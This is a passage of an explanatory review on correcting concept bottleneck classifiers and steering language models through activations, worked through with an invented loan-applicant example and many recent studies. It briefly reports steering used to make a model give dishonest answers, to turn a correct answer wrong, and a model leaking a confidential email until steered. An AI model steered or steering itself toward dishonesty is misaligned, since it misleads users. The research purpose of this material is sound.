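The list of concepts that works best without corrections may not work best when people make corrections. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on simple control tasks and video games. Well-chosen concepts made corrections more effective, by 87% in one environment but only 0.5% in another. One version of the method chose concepts partly by how accurately the model could predict them, and it sometimes did worse once corrections began. A concept that the model predicts badly can still be useful if someone can supply the right value.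 So, as with the choice of f, the bank should also compare candidates after simulated corrections.

Sometimes the list lacks a concept a person needs, such as "has a long-term contract". *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) uses a second network to generate f's weights from a numerical representation of each concept, so developers can add concepts or replace the whole set. The model handled unseen concepts well after one more pass through the training data. This would make it easier to respond when applicants keep raising a missing concept.

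### Why removing a concept doesn't remove its influence

People may also want to remove a concept because the decision shouldn't depend on it. Masking the concept in a SCOM takes effect immediately, but Barker and colleagues warn that this ends only the model's explicit dependence on it. Other concepts that correlate with it remain, and the masked concept has already influenced the weights in f during training.

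Suppose the bank's model has a fourth concept, "born abroad", with a weight of −0.8, because applicants born abroad repaid less often in the bank's past data. They also average 0.4 on "long credit history", compared with 0.8 for everyone else, because they did their earlier borrowing in another country. The two groups are otherwise alike. The table shows the gap between their average scores. As before, the numbers are invented.

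| What the bank does | Gap due to "born abroad" | Gap due to credit history | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the concept | 0.8 | 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Drops it and leaves the other weights alone | 0 | 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Trains f to predict without it | 0 | 1.3 × 0.4 = 0.52 | 0.52 |

Training f without the concept widens the gap again. A short credit history suggests that the applicant was born abroad, and being born abroad helps to predict repayment in the old data, so f gives credit history more weight when birthplace is missing. A SCOM does the same, because training with random masks teaches it to make up for whatever is missing. Some of the remaining gap may be legitimate, since credit history can matter in its own right, but an applicant who hears that the bank has "removed" her birthplace would probably expect no gap.

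Faster retraining doesn't solve this. In *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) delete a concept by estimating the weights that full retraining without it would have produced. After they deleted ten bird concepts, their model scored 0.779 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, and a fully retrained one scored 0.781. The update took at most a few minutes, while retraining took 87 minutes. The method is useful for maintaining a list of concepts, but the bank would end up in the last row of the table because the method imitates retraining.

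Another problem is leakage through the remaining concepts, which *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) reports in a study of gender bias. The paper advises developers who have no labels for the sensitive attribute to remove concepts that seem biased, which can reduce bias. It advises those with labels to keep the concepts and use adversarial debiasing, which trains a second model to predict the attribute and the main model to make that prediction harder.

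A more ambitious approach is to model how the concepts affect each other. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses an artificial hiring task in which a manager favours attractive applicants. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, every concept feeds directly into the output, so fixing the value of one can't block the influence of another. The causal version arranges the concepts in a graph, and when the researchers fixed the value of a concept on the path from "attractive" to "should be hired", the effect of attractiveness fell to zero. But they had designed the task, so they knew the path. A bank would have to find every route from an applicant's birthplace to its decision, including those through concepts that aren't on the list.

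A bank can honestly offer a control that drops a concept from the calculation, but it shouldn't claim that this makes the decision independent of the concept unless it has tested the outputs.

### Which concept to ask about next

Once the list is settled, an officer with ten minutes still has to decide where to start. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a policy called CooP, which gives every unchecked concept a score and asks about the highest:

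score = α × uncertainty + β × effect on the output − γ × cost

Uncertainty is the entropy of the model's prediction for that concept. The effect is the expected change in the probability of the current answer if someone supplied the concept's true value. The developer tunes α, β and γ on held-out data.

Costs can differ widely between concepts. For chest X-rays, the researchers consulted specialists and set the cost at 1 for findings that are very easy to label, 3 for moderately difficult ones and 10 for very difficult ones. They note that asking for sensitive information also has a privacy cost. A bank might count the time an applicant needs to find her contracts as a cost.

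With five questions, CooP was 5–10% more accurate than competing methods on birds, chest X-rays and knees. Chauhan and colleagues took all the answers from dataset labels and ran no trials with people. For one photograph, CooP selected questions about the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were closed. A person looking at the photograph couldn't have answered either question, but the dataset labels supplied answers because they describe the species. A question is only worth putting to someone who has evidence that the model lacks. For "steady income", that is the translator, or an officer who has seen her contracts.

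The loan example shows why the effect on the output matters. Suppose the bank approves applicants above 60%. The translator is at 39%, and the table shows how each possible answer would affect that figure.

| Concept | Predicted value | Uncertainty (bits) | Approval if the answer is no | Approval if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 0.2 | 0.72 | 30% | 76% |
| High debt | 0.3 | 0.88 | 50% | 18% |
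| Long credit history | 0.8 | 0.72 | 22% | 44% |

A policy based on uncertainty alone would ask about debt, although neither answer would get her the loan. Only "steady income" can do that.

CooP's measure of effect would miss this too. It averages the possible results, weighted by their likelihood under the model, and compares that average with the current probability. In a model this simple, the possible rises and falls almost cancel out, so the average moves by less than two percentage points for every concept, and least for steady income.

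*Measuring What Matters* uses the probability that the answer would change the model's prediction, a measure that suits decisions better. In this example, it is 20% for steady income and zero for the other two. It also works for several concepts at once, so it can find pairs of concepts that change the decision only together.

### Simpler models and linked concepts

If f is a complex network, it can be hard to see which concepts matter in a particular case. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) train a simpler model to imitate f, which is called distillation. The simpler model converts every concept to yes or no and adds up the results of several small decision trees, where each path through a tree combines at most three concepts. People then check the concepts on the paths whose contributions differ most between the possible outputs,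 since those paths most affect which answer the model gives.

Distillation lowered accuracy on birds from 79.8% to 75.9%, and on news articles by less than one percentage point. On birds, the simpler model became more accurate than the original after the researchers corrected three of these combinations (up to nine concepts). A bank could avoid the loss by using the trees only to choose questions and the original f to make the prediction. Shen and colleagues also tested this arrangement, and the trees' suggestions helped the original model more than suggestions based on its own weights.

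They also tried the method on a small set of news articles and restaurant reviews that the original model had got wrong. Three PhD students labelled the concepts. In one case, the model gave a review five stars instead of four because it relied on "customer expectations", which the review never mentioned. Only the tree-based method led to a correction, and it took one round. Because the model's original answers were all wrong, the test can't show how often the procedure would change a correct answer to a wrong one.

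These policies treat each answer as information about one concept. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) describes a model in which an answer about one concept also updates the estimates for the others. The model learns typical combinations of concepts, called latent classes, and estimates how likely each one is for the current case. Each answer makes the classes that fit it more likely.

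Suppose the bank's model has two classes, "salaried" and "irregular earner", and gives the translator a 10% probability of being salaried. Income is steady for 90% of the salaried class and 12% of irregular earners, so her value for steady income is about 0.2, as before. When an officer confirms that her income is steady, the probability that she is salaried rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.108) = 45%. If 10% of the salaried class and 32% of irregular earners have high debt, her value for "high debt" falls from 0.30 to 0.22, although nobody has checked her debts.

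On birds, five corrections brought Park's model to 96.9% accuracy, compared with 76.8% for a model that treats the concepts as independent. For an earlier model with linked concepts, the best order of questions depended on the task. Asking about the most uncertain concept worked best on birds, but on everyday objects it was better to ask about the concept expected to most reduce uncertainty about the output. Developers should compare ways of choosing questions on their own task.

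Linked concepts can also limit the damage from wrong answers. In Park's test, each simulated answer had a 20% chance of being wrong. Accuracy on birds, averaged over all stages of correction, was 82% when the model treated every answer as correct and 94% when it allowed for that error rate. The model allows for errors by giving less weight to answers that don't fit the others. This can also hurt unusual applicants. A freelancer with a very steady income may fit none of the classes, so the model could give her true answers too little weight. If the bank uses such a model, it should show her which other values changed after a correction and let her dispute those too.

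All these policies rely on the model's own estimate of where it might be wrong, a weakness that is especially serious for the people a decision is about. If the model had put the translator's steady income at 0.05 instead of 0.2, the error would have been worse, but the estimated chance that an answer would change the decision would have dropped from 20% to 5%. The policy in *Measuring What Matters* triggers a check only when that chance is above 20%, so even at 0.2 nobody would have asked about her income. Such a policy can help an officer decide where to look first, but the translator also needs a way to raise a concept that nobody has asked about.

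## Changing concepts inside a language model

Suppose the bank has a language model read each applicant's account history and write a recommendation, and the model describes the translator's income as unsteady. An officer can't overwrite that value, because an ordinary language model has no list of concepts. Someone must find the pattern in the model's activations that corresponds to steady income, then strengthen it while the model writes.

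### Finding a direction and adding it

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which updates it. To find a concept, a builder runs the model on some texts that have the concept and some that lack it, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

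v = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

While the model runs, a program adds a multiple of v to the activations at that layer (h′ = h + αv) and passes the result to the remaining layers. The model's weights stay the same, so the bank can switch the correction off at any time.

Suppose activations had only two numbers. The first rises as a person's income becomes steadier, and the second is higher for people who have an employer. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and few of them match a concept this closely. In this example, the translator's activations are (2, 1). The table shows two ways of building v for her, again with invented numbers.

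| Texts the builder compares | Average, steady | Average, unsteady | v | Translator after adding v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees with steady incomes and freelancers with unsteady ones | (5, 4) | (2, 1) | (3, 3) | (5, 4) |
| Freelancers with steady incomes and freelancers with unsteady ones | (5, 1) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | (5, 1) |

The first vector also makes the model treat her as an employee, so the recommendation might mention an employer she doesn't have. The second changes only how steady the model considers her income. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes two common choices for the texts without the concept. They can be an arbitrary collection that lacks it or texts that express its opposite. For a correction like the translator's, texts that express the opposite are better, and the two sets of texts should differ in as little else as possible.

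Steering also adds to a value, whereas a concept intervention sets it. If another freelancer is already at (5, 1), the same vector pushes her to (8, 1), well past the average for steady incomes. A builder can avoid this by measuring how far the activations already extend in the direction of v and adding only what is missing:

h′ = h + (t − h·u)u

Here u is v scaled to length 1 and t is the target. With t = 5, the translator gets a push of 3 and the other freelancer gets none. Tests on the open model Qwen3.6-27B suggest that limiting the push in this way helps. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), uniform steering made answers less coherent as its strength increased, while two methods that shifted activations in a more controlled way did not show the same rise in prediction error.

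Even a carefully built vector can fail. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a 2024 finding by Tan and colleagues that the same vector may work on some inputs but have a weaker effect, no effect or even the opposite effect on others. The bank would need to test its vector on many kinds of applicant, not just the translator.

### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength

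Builders mostly find the best layer by trial. *Steering at the Source* (2026) used the layers that an earlier study had found most effective. In Qwen2.5-7B, these were layer 16 for a tendency to make things up and layer 20 for every other trait. In Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 was used for every trait. A bank that changes its model or adds a second concept should therefore repeat the search.

The simplest program adds the vector to the activations at every token. In contrast, Heyman and Vandeputte found that an instruction in a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Their method estimates a separate strength for each token from the activations, which helps to explain why it came closer to prompting than older methods did. In the translator's case, adding the vector matters where the model assesses her income, and can only do harm where it copies out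 her address.

A given α means little by itself, because activations differ in size between models and layers. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), the researchers set it relative to the average length of the activations:

α = r × average length of h

If v has length 1 and the activations have an average length of 40, then r = 0.5 gives α = 20. They observed that the vector added in steering often has to be at least as long as the activations, which hold what the model has computed about a token up to that point.

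Pushes of that size can damage the text. The later layers were trained on activations from ordinary text, and *Why Steering Works* (2026) attributes the damage to steering that takes activations out of that range. In the two-number example, α = 4 would put the translator at (14, 1), although steady incomes average 5 on the first number. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), the benefit of steering levelled off as strength increased, while the text became sharply more repetitive and its perplexity rose. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so high values suggest unnatural writing. A set of measures to preserve fluency reduced perplexity from about 82 to 30 and cut repetition to about a third. The generative meta-model, a second model trained on normal activations, moves steered activations back towards the normal range. This gave a better balance between expressing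 the concept and keeping the text fluent.

In *Steering at the Source*, coherence collapsed sooner when the researchers strengthened a trait than when they suppressed it. Declines in knowledge and fluency scores did not predict the collapse, so a builder has to check directly whether the steered text is coherent.

Steering a model more strongly with a vector doesn't always produce more of the same concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. For a correction, it makes sense to start at a low strength and increase it only until the correction works.

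### Where the vector can come from

Instead of subtracting averages, a builder can get v by training a probe on the same texts and using its weights, which point in the direction that raises the probe's estimate fastest. Chen and colleagues found with their reading and control probes that the best vector for detecting a concept may not be the best for changing it.

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, use a more flexible probe. *Science* published the study in February 2026 under the title *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. At each layer, they train a nonlinear classifier f to predict the concept from the activations at a prompt's last token. For every training example xᵢ, they then compute the gradient ∇f(xᵢ), the direction in which a small change would raise the classifier's estimate most. They combine the gradients in a matrix:

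M = (1/n) × Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The top eigenvector of M is the direction to which the classifier is most sensitive overall. The method retrains the classifier so that differences along the important directions count for more, repeats this several times, and uses the final eigenvector as that layer's steering vector. An eigenvector can point either towards the concept or away from it. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives the usual remedy of flipping the vector if it correlates negatively with the labels.

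Beaglehole and colleagues add these vectors at every layer and every token. They can steer towards two concepts at once by adding a weighted sum of the vectors, and they made Llama-3.1-8B give dishonest answers in Shakespearean English this way. They report that earlier methods based on contrasting examples failed entirely to steer towards some of the concepts they tested.

As few as 64 labelled prompts can be enough to find a vector this way. The team behind the *Science* paper looked for 512 concepts, including fears, moods and favourite places. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* describes the training data for one of them, "conspiracy theorist": 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 that were not. Finding a concept and steering towards it took less than a minute on one graphics processor, according to UC San Diego's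 *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*. The team also observed that newer and larger models were easier to steer.

It is less clear how much the nonlinear classifier contributes. On HaluEval, a test of detecting made-up answers, the team's best detector was right 93.8% of the time, compared with 65.2% for GPT-4o acting as a judge. But logistic regression, also combined across layers, reached 93.5%. The gap was wider on FAVA, another hallucination test, where the team's method scored 68.4% and logistic regression 61.4%. Neither test measured how well the methods change a concept. A builder with one concept and a hundred examples could reasonably start with the difference of averages and try the more elaborate method if that fails.

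All these methods need labelled examples of the concept, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations using only a few of its many thousands of "features" at a time. Each feature has its own vector, which can serve as v. After training, people or another language model label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. A user can then search the labelled features, although the concept she needs may not be among them.

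The labels in a feature catalogue can also mislead. For a 2026 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers collected ten groups of three to five features with similar labels. In each group, only one feature steered the model's answer to a given prompt. For "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features looked as if they might concern blue, but one was not specific to blue. If a catalogue has several features labelled "stable earnings", the bank has to try each one.

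Researchers disagree about how well these features steer models. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply, claims in its full title that sparse autoencoders can outperform those baselines.

The newest alternative is to use single neurons. Each neuron in a language model's MLP blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately, adds a fixed vector to the activations, multiplied by how strongly the neuron fires. This vector can serve as a ready-made steering vector. Researchers had mostly given up on using neurons this way because a single neuron often fires on several unrelated kinds of text.

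In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap picked neurons by looking at what makes them fire and what they add to the output. Without any labelled examples, these neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did, but they were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) suggests why the old objection that one neuron can respond to unrelated topics may matter less for steering. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John, but it adds "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

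Two weeks earlier, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had reached a similar conclusion about Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Most of the model's neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

Pushing a neuron strongly can still have strange effects. The *Neuron Persona Library* records Qwen3-8B's answers to "Who are you?" when each of the model's 442,368 neurons was pushed up and then down. In about 4% of the replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Pushing one neuron made it say it was a smallpox virus.

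The project also found that under strong steering, about a third of replies changed when the only difference was the batch, the set of prompts the computer processed together. A steered recommendation about the translator could therefore depend on which other applications the bank ran at the same time.

### A language model built around named concepts

All these methods require the builder to look for concepts in a model that wasn't designed around them. The company Guide Labs instead trained a language model with concepts built in. Its paper *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes how the model splits its internal representation into three parts: about 33,000 concepts learned from labels, about 100,000 discovered during training, and a residual for everything else.

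In the last step, a language model chooses the next piece of text by giving every possible token a score. In Steerling-8B, that score is a sum of contributions from the individual concepts and the residual, much like the bank's weighted sum. A user can therefore see how much a concept contributed to a token's score and change that contribution without retraining the model.

In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) explains that the program suppresses a concept by removing its contribution before it can influence the text. It injects a concept by adding the concept's vector, but only at positions where the text is still undecided. Steerling-8B has such positions because it is a diffusion model, which starts with hidden positions and fills them in gradually, not always from left to right. The injection weakens as the text fills up, which is meant to protect the text's quality.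 In Nguyen's demonstration, a prompt that began "Things to know before you start" normally led to instructions for installing computer games. When other concepts were injected, the model wrote about entirely different subjects.

The performance figures come from the company itself. Nguyen had a language model judge 2,000 texts, from 20 prompts for each of 100 concepts. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783, while text quality fell 16%, from 1.633 to 1.371. Since quality scores go well above 1, a concept score of 0.783 can't be read as a 78% success rate. Guide Labs also compares the model's general ability with that of LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B. Both date from 2023, so doing better than them is weak evidence of how the model compares with one that a bank might use now.

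Guide Labs reports that concepts account for over 84% of the contributions to token scores, and that removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that the concepts strongly affect the model's output. But the 84% includes the discovered concepts, which had no human labels during training. As with the removed birthplace in the earlier case with four concepts, suppressing a named concept in this model, which has some 133,000, may leave the same information in a discovered concept or the residual.

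The concepts also differ from those in the bank's classifier because many are subjects or tones, such as "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations" or "analytical". Amplifying a subject makes the model write about it more. If the list included "steady income", amplifying it might produce a recommendation that mentioned steady income repeatedly but still concluded that the translator's income was not steady. A correction needs a concept that represents a fact about the applicant, and a builder should check that a concept does this before offering users control over it.

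In June 2026, Guide Labs put an instruction-following version of the model into a chat platform called Clarity. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes the platform's steering button. In one example, a user asks about the fauna of Africa and gets an answer about land animals. The user then types "marine" into a search bar and chooses to amplify "Marine Sea Life", and a comparison panel shows a new answer about fish. Users can also click on a piece of text to see the concepts behind it. Plant and Guo concede that a user could often get the same result by rewording the prompt, and they see more value in suppressing concepts.

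In their example of suppression, the model assumed that the computer scientist it was describing was a man. After they suppressed "Person-Role Nouns", the description was gender neutral. This does not justify their conclusion that one can be more confident in using the chatbot to support hiring, because they changed the wording of one description and did not test any hiring decisions. An employer would need a test like Karvonen and Marks's, with many matched candidates.

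*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes another model of the same kind as Steerling-8B. Its later layers keep only the strongest entries in a list of features, so they can discard some of the disturbance that steering causes. Its best concept score was about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for an ordinary model, and its fluency fell much more slowly as steering strength increased.

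### What people can use today

Most of the available tools are for researchers and developers. The table lists examples that differ in how much technical skill they require.

| Tool | What it offers | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | Search for a feature in an open model and steer it | Public website |
| AI Steerability 360 | Build, combine and compare steering methods | Open-source Python library |
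| Steerling-8B | Amplify or suppress concepts in a base model | Downloadable weights and code |
| Clarity | Do the same in a chat window | Research preview, by invitation |
| Goodfire Ember | Search for and adjust features in two Llama models | Feature interface and API closed in February 2026 |

Someone who can't program can start with Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of open models. Its blog, *The Residual Stream*, still listed a steering tool in the site's menu in November 2026. In one demonstration, the user adds a feature by searching for it, chooses the position in the text where it is most relevant, and sets its strength. Steering with a "California" feature changes the model's answer for the capital of Texas to Sacramento. The example shows that steering can be precise, but also that it works just as well for making a correct answer wrong.

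A developer has more choice, because Beaglehole and colleagues have published their code and IBM's toolkit lets a bank compare steering with the alternatives on its own task. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) divides these alternatives by what they change: the prompt, the model's weights or structure, its activations, or the way it picks words. The toolkit can also combine several methods.

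Hosted services for changing a model's concepts are convenient but can be withdrawn. Goodfire launched Ember, the first such service, in December 2024. One mode chose which features to adjust, and by how much, from a short description. Bissell (2025), in *Why you should care about AI interpretability*, demonstrated Ember with a Llama model that had agreed to keep his email address confidential but revealed it as soon as he asked. After he raised a feature for sensitive information by about 60%, the model refused. According to a note added to the published talk, Goodfire withdrew the feature interface and its API in February 2026. A bank that had built its correction process on Ember would have had to replace it, so a deployer that promises people a control should be able to run the model and its steering vectors itself.

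Steering requires access to a model's activations, so people outside the company can steer a closed model only if the company provides a way to do it. UC San Diego notes that Beaglehole and colleagues could not test their method on commercial models such as Claude. Anthropic once released a version of Claude with a strengthened feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, but Anthropic had chosen the feature. The settings for tone or personality in popular chatbots usually add text to the prompt rather than changing the activations directly. It isn't clear that any major chatbot gives its users more control than that.

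### When a prompt works better

For many purposes, people who can only prompt a model lose little by not having access to its internals. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, prompting worked best overall, and adding a few examples to the prompt improved it further. The best internal method trained its steering vector directly. Subtracting averages did worse, so a builder who tries only this simplest method may underestimate steering.

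How well steering works depends heavily on what the user wants to change. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares steering vectors with prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. Steering averaged 90.8 on personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting, but scored 51.4 on imitating public figures, compared with 89.1 for prompting. The suggested explanation is that a vector can strengthen a disposition the model already has, but can't easily supply knowledge that isn't already active in the conversation. This fits the drop Xu and colleagues saw on specific targets.

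Steering has clearly outperformed written instructions in some comparisons. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports an experiment with seven kinds of question ("modes"). A written instruction did relatively well on two, but steering did better on the other five. Steering's output matched the intended kind with a score above 0.9 on four of the seven. High steering strengths again made the text less fluent.

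A prompt also works on closed models, an officer can write one without help, and the applicant can read it and object to it. Steering is worth the extra work when a model doesn't follow a clear instruction, as in Bissell's demonstration, or when an instruction is unreliable under realistic conditions, as Karvonen and Marks found with race and gender in hiring.

Correcting the model's judgment of the translator requires giving it specific facts about one person, which is the kind of change steering handles worst. The officer should first add the translator's yearly income totals for the past six years to the prompt and ask the model to judge her income by those. A steering vector could make the model more likely to call an income steady, but it would also do this for applicants whose income really was unsteady, and it wouldn't tell the model what the translator earned.

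## How well people correct a classifier's concepts

Most of the gains described so far from correcting classifiers came from simulations in which software looked up the true value of each concept, and researchers still test new medical models this way. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), a paper on cancer imaging, replacing every wrong concept value with the true one raised the diagnosis score (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) by 0.139 for lung nodules but only 0.011 for masses. The paper calls this an oracle analysis because the wrong values were already identified. A doctor or loan officer has to notice the error and know the right value.

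### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In one, 363 participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 classified photographs as one of two species of sparrow. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. The model used six yes-or-no concepts for each task, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. Participants always gave the final answer themselves and never learned whether it was right.

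The researchers compared four levels of support. The table shows how often participants were right.

| What participants saw | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts they could edit | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none but did not differ significantly from each other. On birds, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the group without support.

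The last two rows are the most useful comparison for a builder, because those groups differed only in whether they could edit the concepts. Editing added nothing on emails and one percentage point on birds, which could easily be chance. Seeing the concepts did help when the model got an email wrong. In those cases, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the model's answer.

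The researchers excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited for the bird experiment, mostly for failing attention checks. Two thirds of those who failed were in the group without support. The people left in that group were probably more attentive than average, so the exclusions are more likely to have reduced the measured benefit of support than to have inflated it.

Participants who could edit made about seven changes over ten emails and about ten over ten birds. They changed wrong values more often than right ones, but left most wrong values unchanged. They changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones on emails, and 33% and 5% on birds.

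Changing even 9% of the correct values can add many errors, because a decent model gets most values right. Suppose 20 of every 100 values are wrong. At the email rates, people would fix about four of those and change about seven that were right. At the bird rates, they would fix about seven and change four that were right. Some of the participants' changes were probably experiments, since the instructions invited them to see how the model's answer would change.

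### Did editing help, or did better participants edit?

On birds, participants were right 88% of the time when they had changed at least one concept and 79% when they had not. On emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. In each experiment, about a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded these people, the editing group's accuracy on birds rose to 86%. People who saw only the model's answer were right 79% of the time, and the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049, against the usual threshold of 0.05).

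This comparison suffers from self-selection. The experiment put people into groups mostly at random, so the groups should have been alike on average, but leaving people out of only one group undoes that. Someone who clicks on the concepts probably also looks more carefully at the bird, and would have done well without that option. The group that saw only the answer also included careless people, but they were still counted in its average.

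Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They reply that if motivation explained everything, leaving out the same kind of participant should have brought a comparable improvement on emails, and it did not. This argument has some merit, but extra effort may help more with an unfamiliar bird than with an email. Their supplementary tables also show a smaller improvement on emails, where the editing group's odds of a right answer rose from 1.65 times those of people without support to 2.04 times after the exclusion. An experiment that required a randomly chosen group to check every concept would give a clearer answer.

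Another, simpler reason editing did so little on emails may be that even perfect corrections would hardly have improved the model's answers. With true concept values, the email model was right on 93% of its test emails, compared with 92.3% when it used its own predictions. For the bird model, true values raised accuracy from 81.4% to 100%. These figures cover the full test sets, so the possible gain on the items that participants saw may have been different.

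Bogani and colleagues attribute the difference to other causes. They think editing helps most when people find the task hard and the concepts are easy to identify. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments can't separate the possible explanations because the two tasks differed in difficulty, in how clear their concepts were and in how much the model could improve.

### Dermatologists and Blackjack players

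In the bird and email experiments, the person made the final decision. At the translator's bank, the model recomputes its estimate after a correction and that estimate decides the case, so it matters more whether a correction improves the model's own answer. Furby and colleagues measured this in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*.

They first recruited 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology. Each doctor labelled ten images as either melanoma, a skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right on 70% of the images. It estimated 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and the doctors could adjust each one with a slider.

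Seven of the doctors used the sliders, making 93 changes in total. The concept values generally became more accurate, but the model's diagnoses did not. Only 14 of the changes altered its diagnosis. These seven doctors were right on 78.6% of images and the other five on 78.0%, a difference far too small to be meaningful with so few people.

The second study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who played Blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Its concepts were facts about the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. One version of the model chose the right move in 98.9% of test cases. The other did so in 81.3%, because the researchers had trained it on aces and sevens with a different design from those in the game.

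Twenty-three of the 52 players who could edit the concepts did so. Players who saw the concepts made better moves than those who saw only the suggestion, but editing brought no significant further gain. Editing seemed to help only players who had the weaker model, perhaps because the better model left almost nothing to correct.

Furby and colleagues suggest that people and models rely on different concepts, so a doctor may correct a feature that has little weight in the model. Leakage is another possible cause (see the section on testing corrections).

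Editing also affected how much people followed the model, in opposite directions in the two studies. Blackjack players agreed with the model on 87% of the moves where they edited and 77% of the others. The researchers warn that this can become over-trust, because agreement rose without a matching rise in accuracy. An unsure player may find a suggestion more convincing after watching it respond to a slider.

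The doctors agreed with the model's first answer on 66% of the images where they edited concepts and 82% of the others. Furby and colleagues interpret the lower figure as better-judged trust because it is close to the model's accuracy of 70%. But the doctors may have used the sliders because they already disagreed with the model. A similar rate also doesn't show that they agreed with the model on the images it classified correctly.

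Bogani and colleagues criticise both studies. Each Blackjack group had only 13 people, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Everyone played a first game without the model, but no group played every game without it. In the other study, all the doctors could edit the concepts, so the results can't show how much editing helps beyond just seeing them.

Their other objection is that slider settings can be hard to interpret. Whether the dealer's card is worth 10 is a yes-or-no matter, so it isn't clear what a player means by setting it to 0.6. Furby and colleagues counted a change as a correction only if the participant made it once and ended close to 0 or 1. They classed all other changes, including nearly half of the doctors', as exploring the model. But a doctor who set "scale" to 0.7 may have meant that she was 70% sure.

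### When the person is unsure

Most concept models treat every correction as certain and right. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, tested what happens when people enter probabilities instead. In one experiment, they blended images of handwritten zeros and ones, so that a digit could be mostly a one but partly a zero, and the model had to count the ones. Models trained only on definite labels lost much of the benefit of corrections when the corrections were even slightly uncertain. Training on uncertain labels helped, but too much uncertainty in training made the models worse again.

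Words such as "probably" cause a different problem, because someone has to turn them into numbers. The people who first labelled the bird photographs had marked their answers "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Collins and colleagues tried several values for "probably" and found that the choice could greatly change the model's accuracy. Corrections also became much less useful when the researchers spread a person's doubt over every possible answer. Someone who can't decide whether a beak is dagger-shaped or pointed, for example, may be quite sure that it isn't rounded.

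To see how people express doubt when they can be precise, the researchers asked 89 participants for percentages. Each described two birds on all 28 groups of concepts, which gave 4,984 answers. Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, so things they called 70% likely were true about 70% of the time, but a few were poorly calibrated. Participants also tended to round high probabilities up to 100% and low ones down to 0%. They often answered 50% too, probably because the interface started there.

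Collins and colleagues then used these answers as corrections. Some turned a wrong prediction into a right one, but others did the opposite, even when the software used the correct species to choose which answers to enter. The test was hard, since about half the photographs were ones the models usually got wrong.

In the earlier loan example, entering 0.8 for steady income gave an approval probability of 68%. If the officer means that she is 80% sure, a safer method is to run f twice, once with each possible value, and average the results:

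0.8 × 76% + 0.2 × 30% = 67%

The two methods nearly agree here, but they might not with a more complicated f. An advantage of the second method is that it gives f only the kind of values f was trained on. However, the second method becomes slow if an officer is unsure about many concepts, because ten uncertain values have 1,024 combinations.

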